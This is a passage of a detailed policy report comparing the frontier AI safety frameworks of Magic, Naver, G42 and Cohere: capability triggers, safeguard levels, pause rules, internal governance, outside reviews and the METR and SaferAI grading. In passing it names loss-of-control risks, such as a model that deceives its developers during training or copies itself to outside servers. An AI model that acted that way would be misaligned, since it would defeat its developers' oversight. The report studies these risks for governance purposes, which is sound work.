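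But the post was about safety, and it cited Naver's attendance at the Bletchley summit as evidence of the company's commitment. If Naver wants credit in a safety post for having a frontier model, it should accept the duties its own framework attaches to one. The post doesn't show how Naver classified the model internally. It describes regular attack tests in 14 areas, but the examples, such as hate speech and copyright infringement, are unrelated to losing control of an AI system.

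The underlying problem is that the framework has no test for moving a system from one class to another and names nobody to decide. Magic's 50 per cent threshold is crude, but an outsider who knew a model's score and the range of problems could tell whether the model had reached it.

### G42's comparison with a cleared model

G42 came closest to the reasoning that the Frontier Model Forum later described. In the passage METR quotes, G42 says it starts with preliminary tests related to each dangerous capability. It presumes that its model is below the capability threshold if the model does worse on the relevant open-source benchmarks than an outside model that testers have found "definitively below the capability threshold". If G42 can't rule out a dangerous capability with the preliminary tests, it moves on to in-depth evaluations. In the summary on its website, G42 promises evaluations throughout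 a model's life but doesn't mention the presumption.

For example, suppose that another company's model scores 45 per cent on a biology benchmark and thorough tests show that it can't help a novice make a weapon. If G42's next model scores 41 per cent, G42 can presume the same of that model. If the following one scores 52 per cent, G42 can no longer presume this and has to find other evidence or evaluate the model in depth.

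G42's comparison with a reference model is better than a comparison with the frontier because the reference model must be safe, not just advanced. Once the best models come close to a danger threshold, testers can no longer clear them as safe, so the score that G42's models must stay under stops rising. For example, OpenAI's deep research system would have been a poor reference model after OpenAI warned about it in February 2025.

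The rule has some gaps. It includes no safety margin, so the presumption would cover a model at 44.9 per cent. Other companies test against their own thresholds, and a model that is clearly below Anthropic's might not be clearly below G42's. The rule also makes no exception for models with special training in biology. A model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens will get a low score even if it could answer them correctly. G42 promises to overcome refusals in its evaluations, which deals with the last problem if the promise covers the preliminary tests.

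### A coding test as a measure of every danger

Magic relied on one coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, to decide when to start preparing for four dangers, including biological weapons. METR's template uses LiveCodeBench only for automated AI research and has separate tests for weapons and hacking. Skill at programming contests is probably some indication of general ability, but a model could be average at programming and unusually good at laboratory protocols.

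For Magic itself, the coding trigger will probably start the duties too early rather than too late. The company concentrates on code, so its models should pass 50 per cent in programming before they become equally strong in other fields. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) includes some evidence of this imbalance. Magic measured how well its models predict unseen research papers and estimated how much computing power they need to match the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. It claimed that they need 120 times less computing power than DeepSeek's model for computer science papers, but only 29 times less for physics and 21 times less for mathematics. If a company that specialised in medicine or chemistry copied Magic's trigger, the duties might start too late, because its models might become dangerous in biology long before they passed the coding test.

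### The developer does the measuring

Magic, Naver and G42 all decide for themselves whether a model has set off the trigger. A company that doesn't want to stop work can pick a favourable set of problems or put little effort into getting the best out of its model. Even without cheating, a difference of a point or two can decide whether a model reaches a trigger set at exactly 50 per cent, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that developers run and score the same benchmarks inconsistently.

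Publishing the scores would let readers check whether a model has reached the trigger. In its September 2026 report, Magic says that its largest model solved 72 per cent of a private set of 400 competition mathematics problems, compared with 65 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model this good at mathematics could probably exceed the trigger of 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, but the report doesn't include that score. Under METR's template, the company would have to publish its scores on the chosen benchmarks with each release and go through them with the auditor.

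### Computing power is a poor substitute for ability

Magic's figures also show a weakness in Naver's use of computing power. Magic trained one large model in July 2026 with about 1.91 × 10²⁴ calculations and another in September with about 1.63 × 10²⁴, 15 per cent fewer. Magic says its training method became 24 times as efficient over the same two months, which would make the September model's effective compute roughly 20 times the July model's (24 × 0.85).

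Under a sixfold rule based on computing power alone, a company in this position would record a small decrease in computing power and have no reason to bring its next evaluation forward. Under Anthropic's fourfold rule for effective compute, it would have to test the new model. The 24-fold figure is Magic's own and measures how well the models predict text, not how dangerous they are. Naver wrote only that computing power "can" serve as an indicator, so it could switch to a better measure without abandoning its rule.

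### Fixed scores and moving frontiers

A fixed score falls further behind the frontier as models improve. In mid-2024, 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench was slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed on recent problems. By 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 90.52 per cent, according to Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench*, and Vals AI had archived the benchmark because the best models had little room left to improve on it. Microsoft AI (2026) reported 87.7 per cent for MAI-Thinking-1, the first model from its new development process. A developer can now pass Magic's 50 per cent threshold while far behind the frontier.

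An outdated score therefore makes the trigger go off too early, which wastes money but isn't dangerous. More seriously, the trigger goes off only once. Every later model will also score above 50 per cent, so the company needs another rule for when to test again. The company will also be tempted to raise the score. This can be reasonable if good evaluations have shown that models at the old level are harmless, but a competitor's higher score isn't evidence of that. METR's template allows changes if a committee approves them two weeks in advance and the company publishes them.

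A worse fault of a trigger that follows the frontier is that it may never take effect. Suppose a developer always trails the best models by a year. In January 2027, the leading companies find that their newest models can help novices make biological weapons, and they add strong safeguards. The developer's models reach the same ability in January 2028, but the leaders' models are more capable by then. The developer's models still don't have the "highest" capabilities in Naver's sense or exceed the coding frontier in Magic's. The definition of frontier AI in the Seoul commitments has the same effect. The developer could release a model with a known dangerous ability and no safeguards before any of these frontier-based duties began. Magic's policy is safer than Naver's here because its 50 per cent score threshold is fixed.

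It makes sense for some duties to depend on how a model compares with others currently available. An example framework from August 2025 (METR, 2025) applies a requirement to protect unreleased weights only to models that are at least as capable as an open-weight model already on the market. A thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than one anyone can download. The company still needs to run the cheap tests to find out whether its model is worse.

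## What safeguards follow, and when must work stop?

Of the three companies, G42 made the firmest promise about what to do once a model becomes dangerous. If it can't secure the model's weights to the necessary level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. Magic listed a pause as one possible response "in the worst case". Naver promised to withhold risky systems from release, but set no rule for halting training. None of the three promised to stop its own staff from using a dangerous model.

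### Release, internal use and training

Suppose a company lets its engineers use a newly trained model from April and plans to release it in September. In May, testers find that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. If the company's only promise is not to release such a model, customers can't misuse it, but its engineers may keep using it, a hacker may copy the weights, and the company may train it further.

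METR says training can itself be dangerous because the developer may lack the security to prevent theft of the weights, and because some problems, such as a model that deceives its developers, can be detected and dealt with only during training.

Paragraph IV of the Seoul text covers development and deployment but doesn't mention internal use separately, so a signatory could take "deploy" to mean only release to customers.

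### G42's two scales

G42 set out four Deployment Mitigation Levels, which protect products used outside the company against misuse, and four Security Mitigation Levels, which protect model weights and sensitive data against theft. The table combines the goals in the full document with the examples on G42's website.

| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards; nothing new needed for catastrophic dangers | Nothing new needed for catastrophic dangers; open-source release possible |
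| 2 | Even a determined person can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks. Examples: real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Theft is "highly unlikely", even by state-sponsored groups. Examples: access controls, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Resists sophisticated attempts at misuse. Examples: red-teaming, phased release | Resists concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets. Examples: encryption, access that requires several people |
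| 4 | Resists concerted, state-supported attempts at misuse. Example: "maximum safety protocols" | Resists concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights. Example: "maximum security measures" |

G42's thresholds for biological weapons and hacking each require level 2 on both scales. No threshold yet requires level 3 or 4, the top half of each scale. G42 promised that once a model reached a threshold, it would define a more advanced one with stronger requirements, such as level 3. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that G42 gave no reason in advance to think that level 3 would be enough.

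G42's plan also needs editing because its safeguard levels are inconsistent. Security levels 3 and 4 have almost the same goal, but level 3 is slightly broader because it includes algorithmic secrets. G42 describes deployment level 3 as suitable for models "approaching significant capability thresholds", yet requires only deployment level 2 for a model that has already reached one of G42's thresholds.

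Level 2 still rules out open weights for a model that reaches either threshold, because a company can't make theft of the weights highly unlikely while letting anyone download them. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 is more permissive, allowing the company to accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

G42's deployment goal also covers more risks than its thresholds do. G42 has no threshold for chemical weapons, but a model that crosses the biological threshold must also refuse to give chemical weapons advice. A model that was dangerous only in chemistry would not trigger this protection.

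### When G42 must pause

If G42 can't achieve the necessary level of deployment safeguards, the model's deployment "must be restricted", and if it can't achieve the necessary security level, further capabilities development "must be paused". The division makes sense because filters and monitoring protect against misuse by customers, while security protects the model's weights, which exist even if the company doesn't release the model.

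"Must" is the strongest wording such a promise can use, but "restricted" still allows some deployment. G42 could limit a model with inadequate filters to fifty corporate customers and keep its promise, whereas paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments requires a company in the extreme case not to deploy at all. G42's promise about training is stricter, because it has no exception for competitors' behaviour and seems to exempt only work that doesn't make the model more capable, such as safety research.

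The required levels "must be achieved before the capability threshold is reached", so G42 has to plan ahead. If it expected a model to reach the hacking threshold in six months but needed ten months to finish its security work, it would have to delay the model by four months. Planning ahead is better than waiting for a bad test result, but it depends on accurate forecasts. An unexpected jump in ability could leave G42 with a dangerous model and unfinished defences.

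### Magic's mitigations

In the policy text that METR quotes, Magic says that if its evaluations detect one of the four dangers, deployment mitigations "will be required" before it makes a model widely available. But it gives only two examples of measures it "might employ": training the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring its output, for which it "may" use classifiers, programs that detect signs of serious misuse. Magic expected to need other kinds of mitigation too, and promised to publish the full set by the time it finished implementing the policy.

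The phrase "wide use" would allow Magic to release a model to selected customers without the mitigations. METR doesn't count Magic among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. That seems a little harsh, since Magic made mitigations a condition of wide release and promised sufficient protective measures before publicly releasing any model that beat the current frontier in coding.

Magic put particular emphasis on security, because refusals and monitoring generally work only while the company has sole possession of the weights. It promised two measures based on RAND's recommendations:

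- Stronger controls would make it "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors" to steal the weights.
- Internal barriers would limit who could reach its training systems, code and model parameters.

Magic committed to these measures "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient in one of the four dangerous areas, which is later than G42's rule requires. If a test revealed such proficiency in June and the new controls weren't ready until December, the weights would have only Magic's ordinary protection for six months.

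Magic also has two rules for halting work. It must halt further development if a model passes the coding trigger before adequate evaluations are ready. If the risk from one of the four dangers passes a "red-line", Magic "will adopt" safety measures, which "include delaying or pausing development in the worst case" until it has mitigated or contained the danger. Magic doesn't explain what the worst case is, so it could respond to a dangerous result with better filters and keep training, an option it doesn't have when adequate evaluations aren't ready.

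On internal use, Magic says only that automated detection of misuse "may also apply". That could help the company notice an employee misusing a model, but it doesn't commit the company to stop using the model.

### Naver's release decisions

The strictest decision in Naver's misuse matrix is not to deploy a special-purpose system with a high need for guardrails. But Naver introduces this case with "in theory", and elsewhere in the framework it says that if a system needs guardrails, the company should reduce the risks and deploy "only when risks are sufficiently mitigated", with no exception for special-purpose systems. Naver might therefore release such a system later, once it decides that the safeguards are good enough.

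Naver's general rule is more demanding. The company "should only deploy AI systems if those safeguards have proven effective in mitigating risks". Following this rule would require evidence before every release that the safeguards work, though Naver doesn't describe a test or a pass mark. One safeguard is to restrict specialised abilities in general products. For example, Naver could block detailed help with toxic chemistry in a public chatbot while giving authorised chemists a separate system.

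Naver has no rule for pausing training, restricting internal use or protecting weights. These gaps matter most for loss of control, one of the two risks its framework is meant to address. If a quarterly evaluation found that a model could copy itself to outside servers, withholding the model from customers wouldn't prevent it from doing so during training or while Naver's engineers were using it.

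### The promises beside paragraph IV

| Kind of stop | Seoul text, paragraph IV | Magic | Naver (2024) | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Required if mitigations can't keep the risk below the threshold | No wide release without mitigations | Delay, restriction or no deployment, depending on the cell | Deployment "must be restricted" without the necessary safeguards |
| No internal use | Not mentioned separately | No promise | No promise | No promise |
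| No further training | Required on the same condition as for release | Required if evaluations aren't ready; one option if a danger is found | No promise | Required if the necessary security is missing |

G42 comes closest to meeting paragraph IV, although it could still allow a restricted release where the paragraph calls for no release at all. It also doesn't have to pause training if only its deployment safeguards are inadequate. Naver meets roughly half of the paragraph at best. Magic addresses both halves but leaves most of the decision about training to its own discretion.

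METR's checklist is less precise. Its December 2025 edition credits both G42 and Nvidia with conditions for halting development, but the Nvidia passage it quotes refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without explaining when that would be. G42's "must be paused" is much more specific, and firmer than Google DeepMind's current wording. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

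### G42's level 2 and Anthropic's ASL-3

G42's level 2 and Anthropic's ASL-3 serve a similar purpose, since both apply to models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The main difference is that only Anthropic explained how it would have to show that its safeguards worked.

For protection against misuse, Anthropic set seven criteria. Besides the attack tests and quick repairs described earlier, it must:

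- identify the ways in which someone could misuse the model catastrophically;
- build several layers of defence, so that one layer can catch what another misses;
- decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk remains acceptable, and review the system regularly;
- set conditions for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards;
- document how the model will meet the standard on a partner's systems.

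G42's summary lists monitoring, prompt filters and anomaly detection for level 2. These are reasonable tools, but listing them doesn't show whether they work. If testers tried 100 ways of getting weapons advice past a filter and 20 succeeded, a determined person could probably get the advice, and G42 would not have met the goal of level 2. G42 would need a procedure like Anthropic's to discover such a failure. It lists red-teaming and adversarial testing of deployed systems as examples for level 3, although level 2 already requires resistance to determined users.

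G42's security goal is more ambitious than that of Anthropic's ASL-3, which covers state-sponsored programmes only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. G42 included state-sponsored groups, without this limit, among the thieves who should be highly unlikely to succeed. G42's level 2 is therefore not the same as the RAND level 2 that Google DeepMind chose, despite the shared number.

### Could a small developer meet the higher levels?

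A small developer probably couldn't meet G42's security levels 3 and 4 alone, and might struggle with level 2 if "state sponsored" includes a government's best hackers. Anthropic estimated that even its less demanding ASL-3 security needed a sizeable share of its staff. Google DeepMind recommended security level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but said the frontier AI field as a whole would have to adopt it.

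Microsoft, which has far more money than any of the smaller signatories, conceded that securing models with critical risk levels would need further work and investment. It listed a physical limit on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights as one likely measure. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, copying them would take more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice. But the limit also hinders legitimate work, and it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

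A start-up can get some protection from its cloud provider. Amazon, for example, says it encrypts model data stored on its computing clusters and requires hardware security tokens for access to its own models. The start-up would still have to decide which employees can open its model files, and protect those employees' accounts.

G42 must pause if it can't reach the required security level. But its pause rule includes no promise like Anthropic's to delete weights it couldn't secure, so the company could stop training and leave the dangerous weights it already has on the same inadequately protected servers.

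Magic promised only that it would "eventually" make theft extremely difficult for states, so it could remain vulnerable to states for years without breaking its promise. Naver has set no security level.

Under G42's stricter promise, the pause could last for years if level 2 really means defeating state-sponsored thieves. The company would then have a strong commercial reason to decide that theft was already "highly unlikely". G42 could have reduced that incentive by adopting Anthropic's narrower list of attackers and saying what evidence would show that its defences were adequate.

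## Who inside the company decides, and who outside it checks?

Cohere's chief scientist decides whether a model is ready for customers. Naver gave the final decision to its board or a risk management committee. G42 set up a four-person governance board without clearly giving it the power to block a release, and Magic didn't say who approves releases. Of the four companies, only G42 promised regular outside reviews.

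These arrangements matter because the frameworks leave much to judgement. Someone at G42 has to decide whether theft of a model's weights is "highly unlikely", and someone at Naver whether a chatbot's need for guardrails is high or low. Someone whose bonus depends on the launch may judge these questions differently from someone whose job is to prevent accidents.

### The final say

Cohere has the simplest arrangement, since its chief executive delegates the whole decision to one person. If a model turns out to be unsafe, it will be clear who approved it. But nobody is responsible for challenging that decision under the framework.

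At Magic, the engineering team runs the coding tests, "potentially in collaboration with external advisers". According to the policy text that METR quotes, the engineers must tell the company's leaders and board immediately if a model passes the threshold. Magic also promised to appoint someone to report to the board every quarter on the latest scores and progress in carrying out the policy. This is a good rule for a small company, because the directors hear about safety even when nothing has gone wrong. The board must also approve any increase in the threshold. But in these passages Magic doesn't identify who approves a release.

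Naver described three layers of governance in 2024. Its Future AI Center brought teams together to discuss the risks of AI systems, a risk management working group chose which issues to raise with the board, and the board or the risk management committee made the final decision. The working group is the weak point, because the board might never hear of a risk the group dismissed, such as a chatbot's knowledge of pathogens. Naver didn't say who sat in the group or which issues it had to pass on, and in a later version of the framework the company still promised to give its governance "concrete shape".

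G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees "all frontier model operations". G42 named its four members in February 2025:

- Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, who leads the board
- Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI
- Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk
- Martin Edelman, general counsel

The board checks whether G42's most capable models comply with the framework, investigates reports of breaches and prepares a plan for dealing with them. It refers serious breaches to the company's Executive Leadership Committee, which must also approve any change to the framework and so can reject a stricter rule the board proposes.

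By October 2025, a new committee had apparently taken over the board's work. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee, which approves high-risk uses before deployment. A separate Review Committee can halt a project "in extreme cases". These powers are stronger than those G42 listed for the original board. However, both committees "evaluate and approve", while a third group, the Responsible AI Team, is responsible for signing off projects, so it is unclear whose refusal would be final.

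### Do the judges depend on the release?

At Magic, the people who run the tests also build the product. They may have to stop their own work if the score is too high, and at a start-up they probably own shares. They therefore have more reason to check for mistakes when the model scores 51 per cent than when it scores 49 per cent.

Cohere has a similar problem. The modelling team presumably tests models it helped build, and the chief scientist presumably has some responsibility for the research behind them. Outside firms test the security of major releases, but those tests wouldn't show whether a model had become better at writing malware.

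Naver's directors were less involved in the work, so they were less attached to any particular model. They also knew less about the work and relied on the working group for information.

All four members of G42's board have jobs in responsible AI, risk or law, so on paper it looks the most independent. But Jackson, who led the board that was supposed to review risk assessments, was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that housed the Safety Evaluation Suite and was responsible for its tests. G42 used the suite to build a public ranking of models by their risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and presented the ranking as a way of putting the framework into practice.

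G42 later wrote that its Review Committee "maintains no conflicts of interest" with any team in the group. That may be true of individual projects, but a committee inside the company can't be fully independent of the group's chief executive, who also gives the Executive Council, the highest body in the new structure, its authority.

The leading developers haven't solved this either, since the people who run Anthropic and OpenAI also take part in judging their models. But Anthropic's chief executive at least has to share the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Even a small company could appoint a second judge. Cohere, for instance, could have required its head of security to agree before the chief scientist released a model.

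### Reporting a breach

If a company skips a test, its own employees are likely to know first. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy lets staff report a possible breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement agreements would not stop staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected violation and promises to investigate.

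G42's original board had the power to investigate reports, and by October 2025 the company had a hotline called G42 Voice for making them. An outside firm runs it, callers can remain anonymous, and business partners can use it as well as employees. In one respect this is better than Anthropic's system, because the first person to receive the complaint doesn't work for the company. G42 also has a policy against retaliation. (Its Executive Council has the odd task of "removing disincentives for neglecting" governance steps, which is presumably a slip, since it would make neglect easier.)

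Neither Naver nor Cohere included a reporting channel in its framework, and the passages METR quotes from Magic's policy don't mention one. Cohere pays outsiders who find security flaws, but that scheme wouldn't help an engineer who saw the company ignore its own release condition.

Anonymity is also harder to provide at a small company. If only three people ran a test and one of them reports that someone changed the results, the chief executive can probably guess who made the report. A start-up therefore has a greater need for a rule against retaliation, or for someone outside the company whom employees can approach.

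### Three kinds of outside check

Outsiders can test a model, judge whether the framework is good enough, or check whether the company follows it. These checks can have different results. Suppose a company promises to ask each new model 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens, and to withhold any model that gets more than 40 right. Its latest model gets 35 right, so the company releases it. An auditor confirms from the records that the company kept its promise. A biologist reads the framework and objects that a model could do badly on these questions and still guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. A tester then finds that the released model can guide a novice in this way.

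Paragraph VIII of the Seoul text mentions all three checks but doesn't require any of them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls a check on the framework's quality an adequacy review and a check on the company's conduct a compliance review.

| Company | Testing the model | Judging the framework | Checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
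| Magic | Outside advisers may help | Outside advisers give input before Magic raises its threshold | No promise |
| Naver (2024) | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| G42 | "Independent teams" test frontier models, according to the October 2025 report | Annual external review | Annual external review, according to the press release |
| Cohere | Independent security tests before major releases; outsiders may join red-teaming | Feedback from two non-profits on the first version | No promise |

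Cohere makes the most definite promises about testing. It named NIST, the American standards agency, and Humane Intelligence as outside organisations that might take part in its red-teaming. These exercises follow "realistic use cases", so they probably wouldn't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. G42 doesn't make clear whether its "independent teams" come from outside the company, so they may be independent only of the developers.

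It is not entirely clear whether G42 promised reviews of its framework's adequacy, of its own compliance with the framework, or of both. In the passage of the framework that METR quotes, the annual external review is meant "to ensure adequacy" and compares G42's practices with industry standards, while the press release describes annual reviews "to ensure compliance". A reviewer who looked only at adequacy could approve a well-designed framework that G42 was ignoring. Homewood and colleagues name G42 and Anthropic as the companies that had committed to compliance reviews. That fits the press release and the October 2025 report, in which G42 still wrote of annual compliance audits in the future tense.

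G42 also promised an annual transparency report, which can give outsiders useful facts, such as the existence of the hotline. But the report is the company's own account and doesn't replace any of the three checks.

### Where the smaller companies went further

G42 promised more on compliance than OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. OpenAI commits to outside audits of its security controls, which are only part of its framework. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework provides for a yearly assessment of whether the company has followed it, but doesn't assign this to outsiders.

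A yearly outside review of the framework's adequacy is also unusual. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither arrangement requires an outside expert to review the whole framework every year.

Magic's rule requiring outside advice when it raises its threshold is a smaller example. A company is most likely to loosen a limit when the limit is about to cost it money, so that is a sensible time to require outside advice. The passages METR quotes from OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no such requirement.

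The leading companies promised more on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's current framework provides for independent evaluations when the company decides a release warrants deeper testing and the evaluations are "available and feasible". That leaves OpenAI plenty of discretion, but the tests would at least cover the most serious risks.

Naver promised no outside check of its models, framework or records, although it described partnerships with universities and a public red-teaming event that had already taken place. METR nevertheless credits all twelve published frameworks with "accountability", a category meant to cover both internal and external oversight.

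### What a compliance review involves

A company that wants a compliance review has to decide who will do it, what they may see, how they will judge compliance, how much to publish, how to respond to any failures and how often to repeat the review. Homewood and colleagues suggest three sets of answers.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the field |
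| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of how procedures work in practice, and access to technical systems |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
| Published result | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to failures | No delays | Delay some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until the company complies in key areas |
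| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

How much a reviewer can verify depends heavily on the type of evidence available. G42, for example, promised that its board would routinely review the company's most capable models. A reviewer could confirm from an organisation chart that the board existed, see from the minutes which models it had discussed, and ask in interviews whether it had ever demanded a change. Checking that the model the board discussed was the one G42 released would require access to the technical records.

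"Controls" turn a general promise into specific steps that a company either took or didn't. For Magic, these might include four reports to the board each year, a named person who writes them, and a coding score recorded after each training run.

Accounting firms know how to conduct reviews and protect confidential information, but usually know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR, which employs at least one of the paper's authors, have the opposite strengths, so the paper suggests combining the two. METR helped shape G42's framework, so it would be an awkward choice to judge whether that framework is adequate, but it would have less of a conflict in checking whether G42 had followed it.

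The minimalist version offers outsiders very little, because a company could announce that a famous accounting firm had reviewed it, keep the findings secret and change nothing. An annual review with a published result would be much more useful, even if it covered only a few important promises.

### What reviews can and can't catch

The paper cites research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. They may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't mentioned to senior managers. A published result can reassure customers, governments and competitors. Reassuring competitors could be especially helpful because several developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if others are less careful, and evidence that a competitor is keeping its promises would give them less excuse to do so.

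External review has risks too. A reviewer may leak information or store it carelessly. One study cited in the paper found that third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Staff may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs or pay. Because the company chooses and pays the reviewer, the reviewer may be too lenient in the hope of being hired again.

Vague promises are harder to check. A reviewer could easily find out whether Naver carried out its quarterly evaluations of frontier systems, but not whether risks had been "sufficiently mitigated", because Naver never explained what that meant. At Cohere, the reviewer would have to ask the company what counts as a "significant" regression, then judge it by its own answer. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one that had made demanding promises. Homewood and colleagues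 recommend more precise frameworks and suggest that reviewers point out any commitments they can't assess. An adequacy review would also help, because its reviewers could criticise the vagueness itself.

Anthropic's promised review is deliberately limited to its main procedural commitments and does not cover "substantive outcomes". The reviewer might confirm that Anthropic tested a model on time without deciding whether the company interpreted the results correctly.

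### Can a small company afford one?

Homewood and colleagues concede that reviews may be too expensive for smaller AI companies, because some of the work is the same however narrow the review is. The company has to negotiate terms, vet the reviewer, protect confidential information and find time for interviews. If this takes 400 hours of staff time, it averages about five minutes per employee at a company of 5,000 but a full working day at a start-up of 50, where most of the work would fall on the few people who understand the evaluations.

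The paper suggests that a company can reduce the burden of a review by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer, involving its lawyers early and agreeing at an initial meeting on what the review will cover. It can also check its own compliance first and fix the obvious problems. These steps would save time, but a start-up would still have to pay for the review. The paper also suggests choosing a more minimalist review, but that saves money partly by leaving out the evidence and publicity that make a review worthwhile.

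Of the four companies here, Magic can most plausibly say that it can't afford a full review. But its policy contains little to check until a model passes the coding threshold, so a reviewer could probably go through the scores and board reports in a few days. Magic could also hold regular discussions with an outside auditor, as in METR's template for developers behind the frontier.

The cost objection is much weaker for G42 and Naver, which are large companies, and Cohere already pays outsiders to test major releases. Cost also can't explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have far more money than any of these three, had not promised compliance reviews.

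## How have independent assessors graded the frameworks?

The two organisations that compared the documents in most detail, METR and SaferAI, both put G42 first among the four smaller signatories, followed by Magic, Naver and Cohere. SaferAI scored G42's framework above Google DeepMind's, but gave each of the other three less than a third of Anthropic's score. The results depend on what the assessors chose to count. Both organisations had also advised G42 on the framework they later examined.

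### An early rubric and a checklist

In September 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric with seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but did not apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues object that criteria such as "robustness" identify an important quality but don't specify which practices would satisfy them. For example, one grader might give Magic's policy a B for robustness because it includes a rule for halting work, while another might give it a D because that rule depends on a single coding test.

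METR's *Common Elements* avoids this problem because it checks only whether each of nine components is present. The table shows its December 2025 results for the four smaller signatories. METR lists the companies under each component but doesn't rank them, so the totals are a simple count.

| Component | Magic | Naver | G42 | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No | Yes | No |
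| Security of model weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards on deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Tests for a model's full abilities | No | No | Yes | No |
| Timing of evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plans to update the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
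| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **9** | **4** |

In 2024, METR identified the components on this checklist by studying the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It then looked for them in other companies' policies. Those three companies were therefore bound to do well. The checklist measures how closely a framework resembles theirs, so a company would get no credit for a good idea that none of the three had used.

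### How SaferAI scored the documents

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI tried to measure how thorough the commitments were. They took 65 criteria from a model of risk management that several of them had published earlier, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
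- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and how it measures whether a model exceeds that level.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, and checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the company.

For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A score of 0 meant that the document didn't mention the subject, and 50 meant a reasonable treatment with important gaps. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies. The group published its reasons for all 780 scores.

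| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | G42 | Magic | Naver | Cohere | Median of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 17% | 12% | 7% | 7% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% | 18% | 14% | 7% | 5% | 17% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% | 24% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 11% | 38% | 10% | 17% | 7% | 20% |
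| **Total** | **34%** | **33%** | **20%** | **24%** | **11%** | **10%** | **8%** | **18%** |

None of these totals is high. Stelling and colleagues call their standard "aspirational" and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company would score 51 per cent if it copied the best provision in any framework for each criterion, which makes 51 a fairer target than 100. Anthropic reaches about two-thirds of that target, G42 almost half, and Magic, Naver and Cohere between 15 and 22 per cent of it.

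### Where the points went

The smaller companies scored furthest below Anthropic on governance and treatment. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, 75 for the Long-Term Benefit Trust and 90 for protecting staff who report problems. Magic and Naver scored 0 on all three. Cohere scored 25 on the first, because its chief executive delegates decisions to the chief scientist, and 0 on the other two.

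On treatment, Anthropic scored 64 per cent for monitoring its models' capabilities. G42 scored 31, Naver 23, Magic 16 and Cohere 0. For measures that protect model weights, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40, G42 34, Cohere 19, Magic 6 and Naver 0. Cohere's long passages on information security therefore helped it beat Magic and Naver on treatment, although it came last overall.

Two promises supplied about a third of the total score for Naver's short framework. Naver scored 90 per cent for evaluation frequency because of its three-monthly schedule and sixfold rule. This criterion is worth 1.25 per cent of the total, so it added about 1.1 points. Naver also scored 90 per cent for board oversight because it wrote that the board or the risk management committee makes the final decision. That added 2.25 points.

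Naver's score for board oversight seems generous, because a working group chooses which risks the board hears about. Without those points, its governance score would fall from 17 per cent to about 8.

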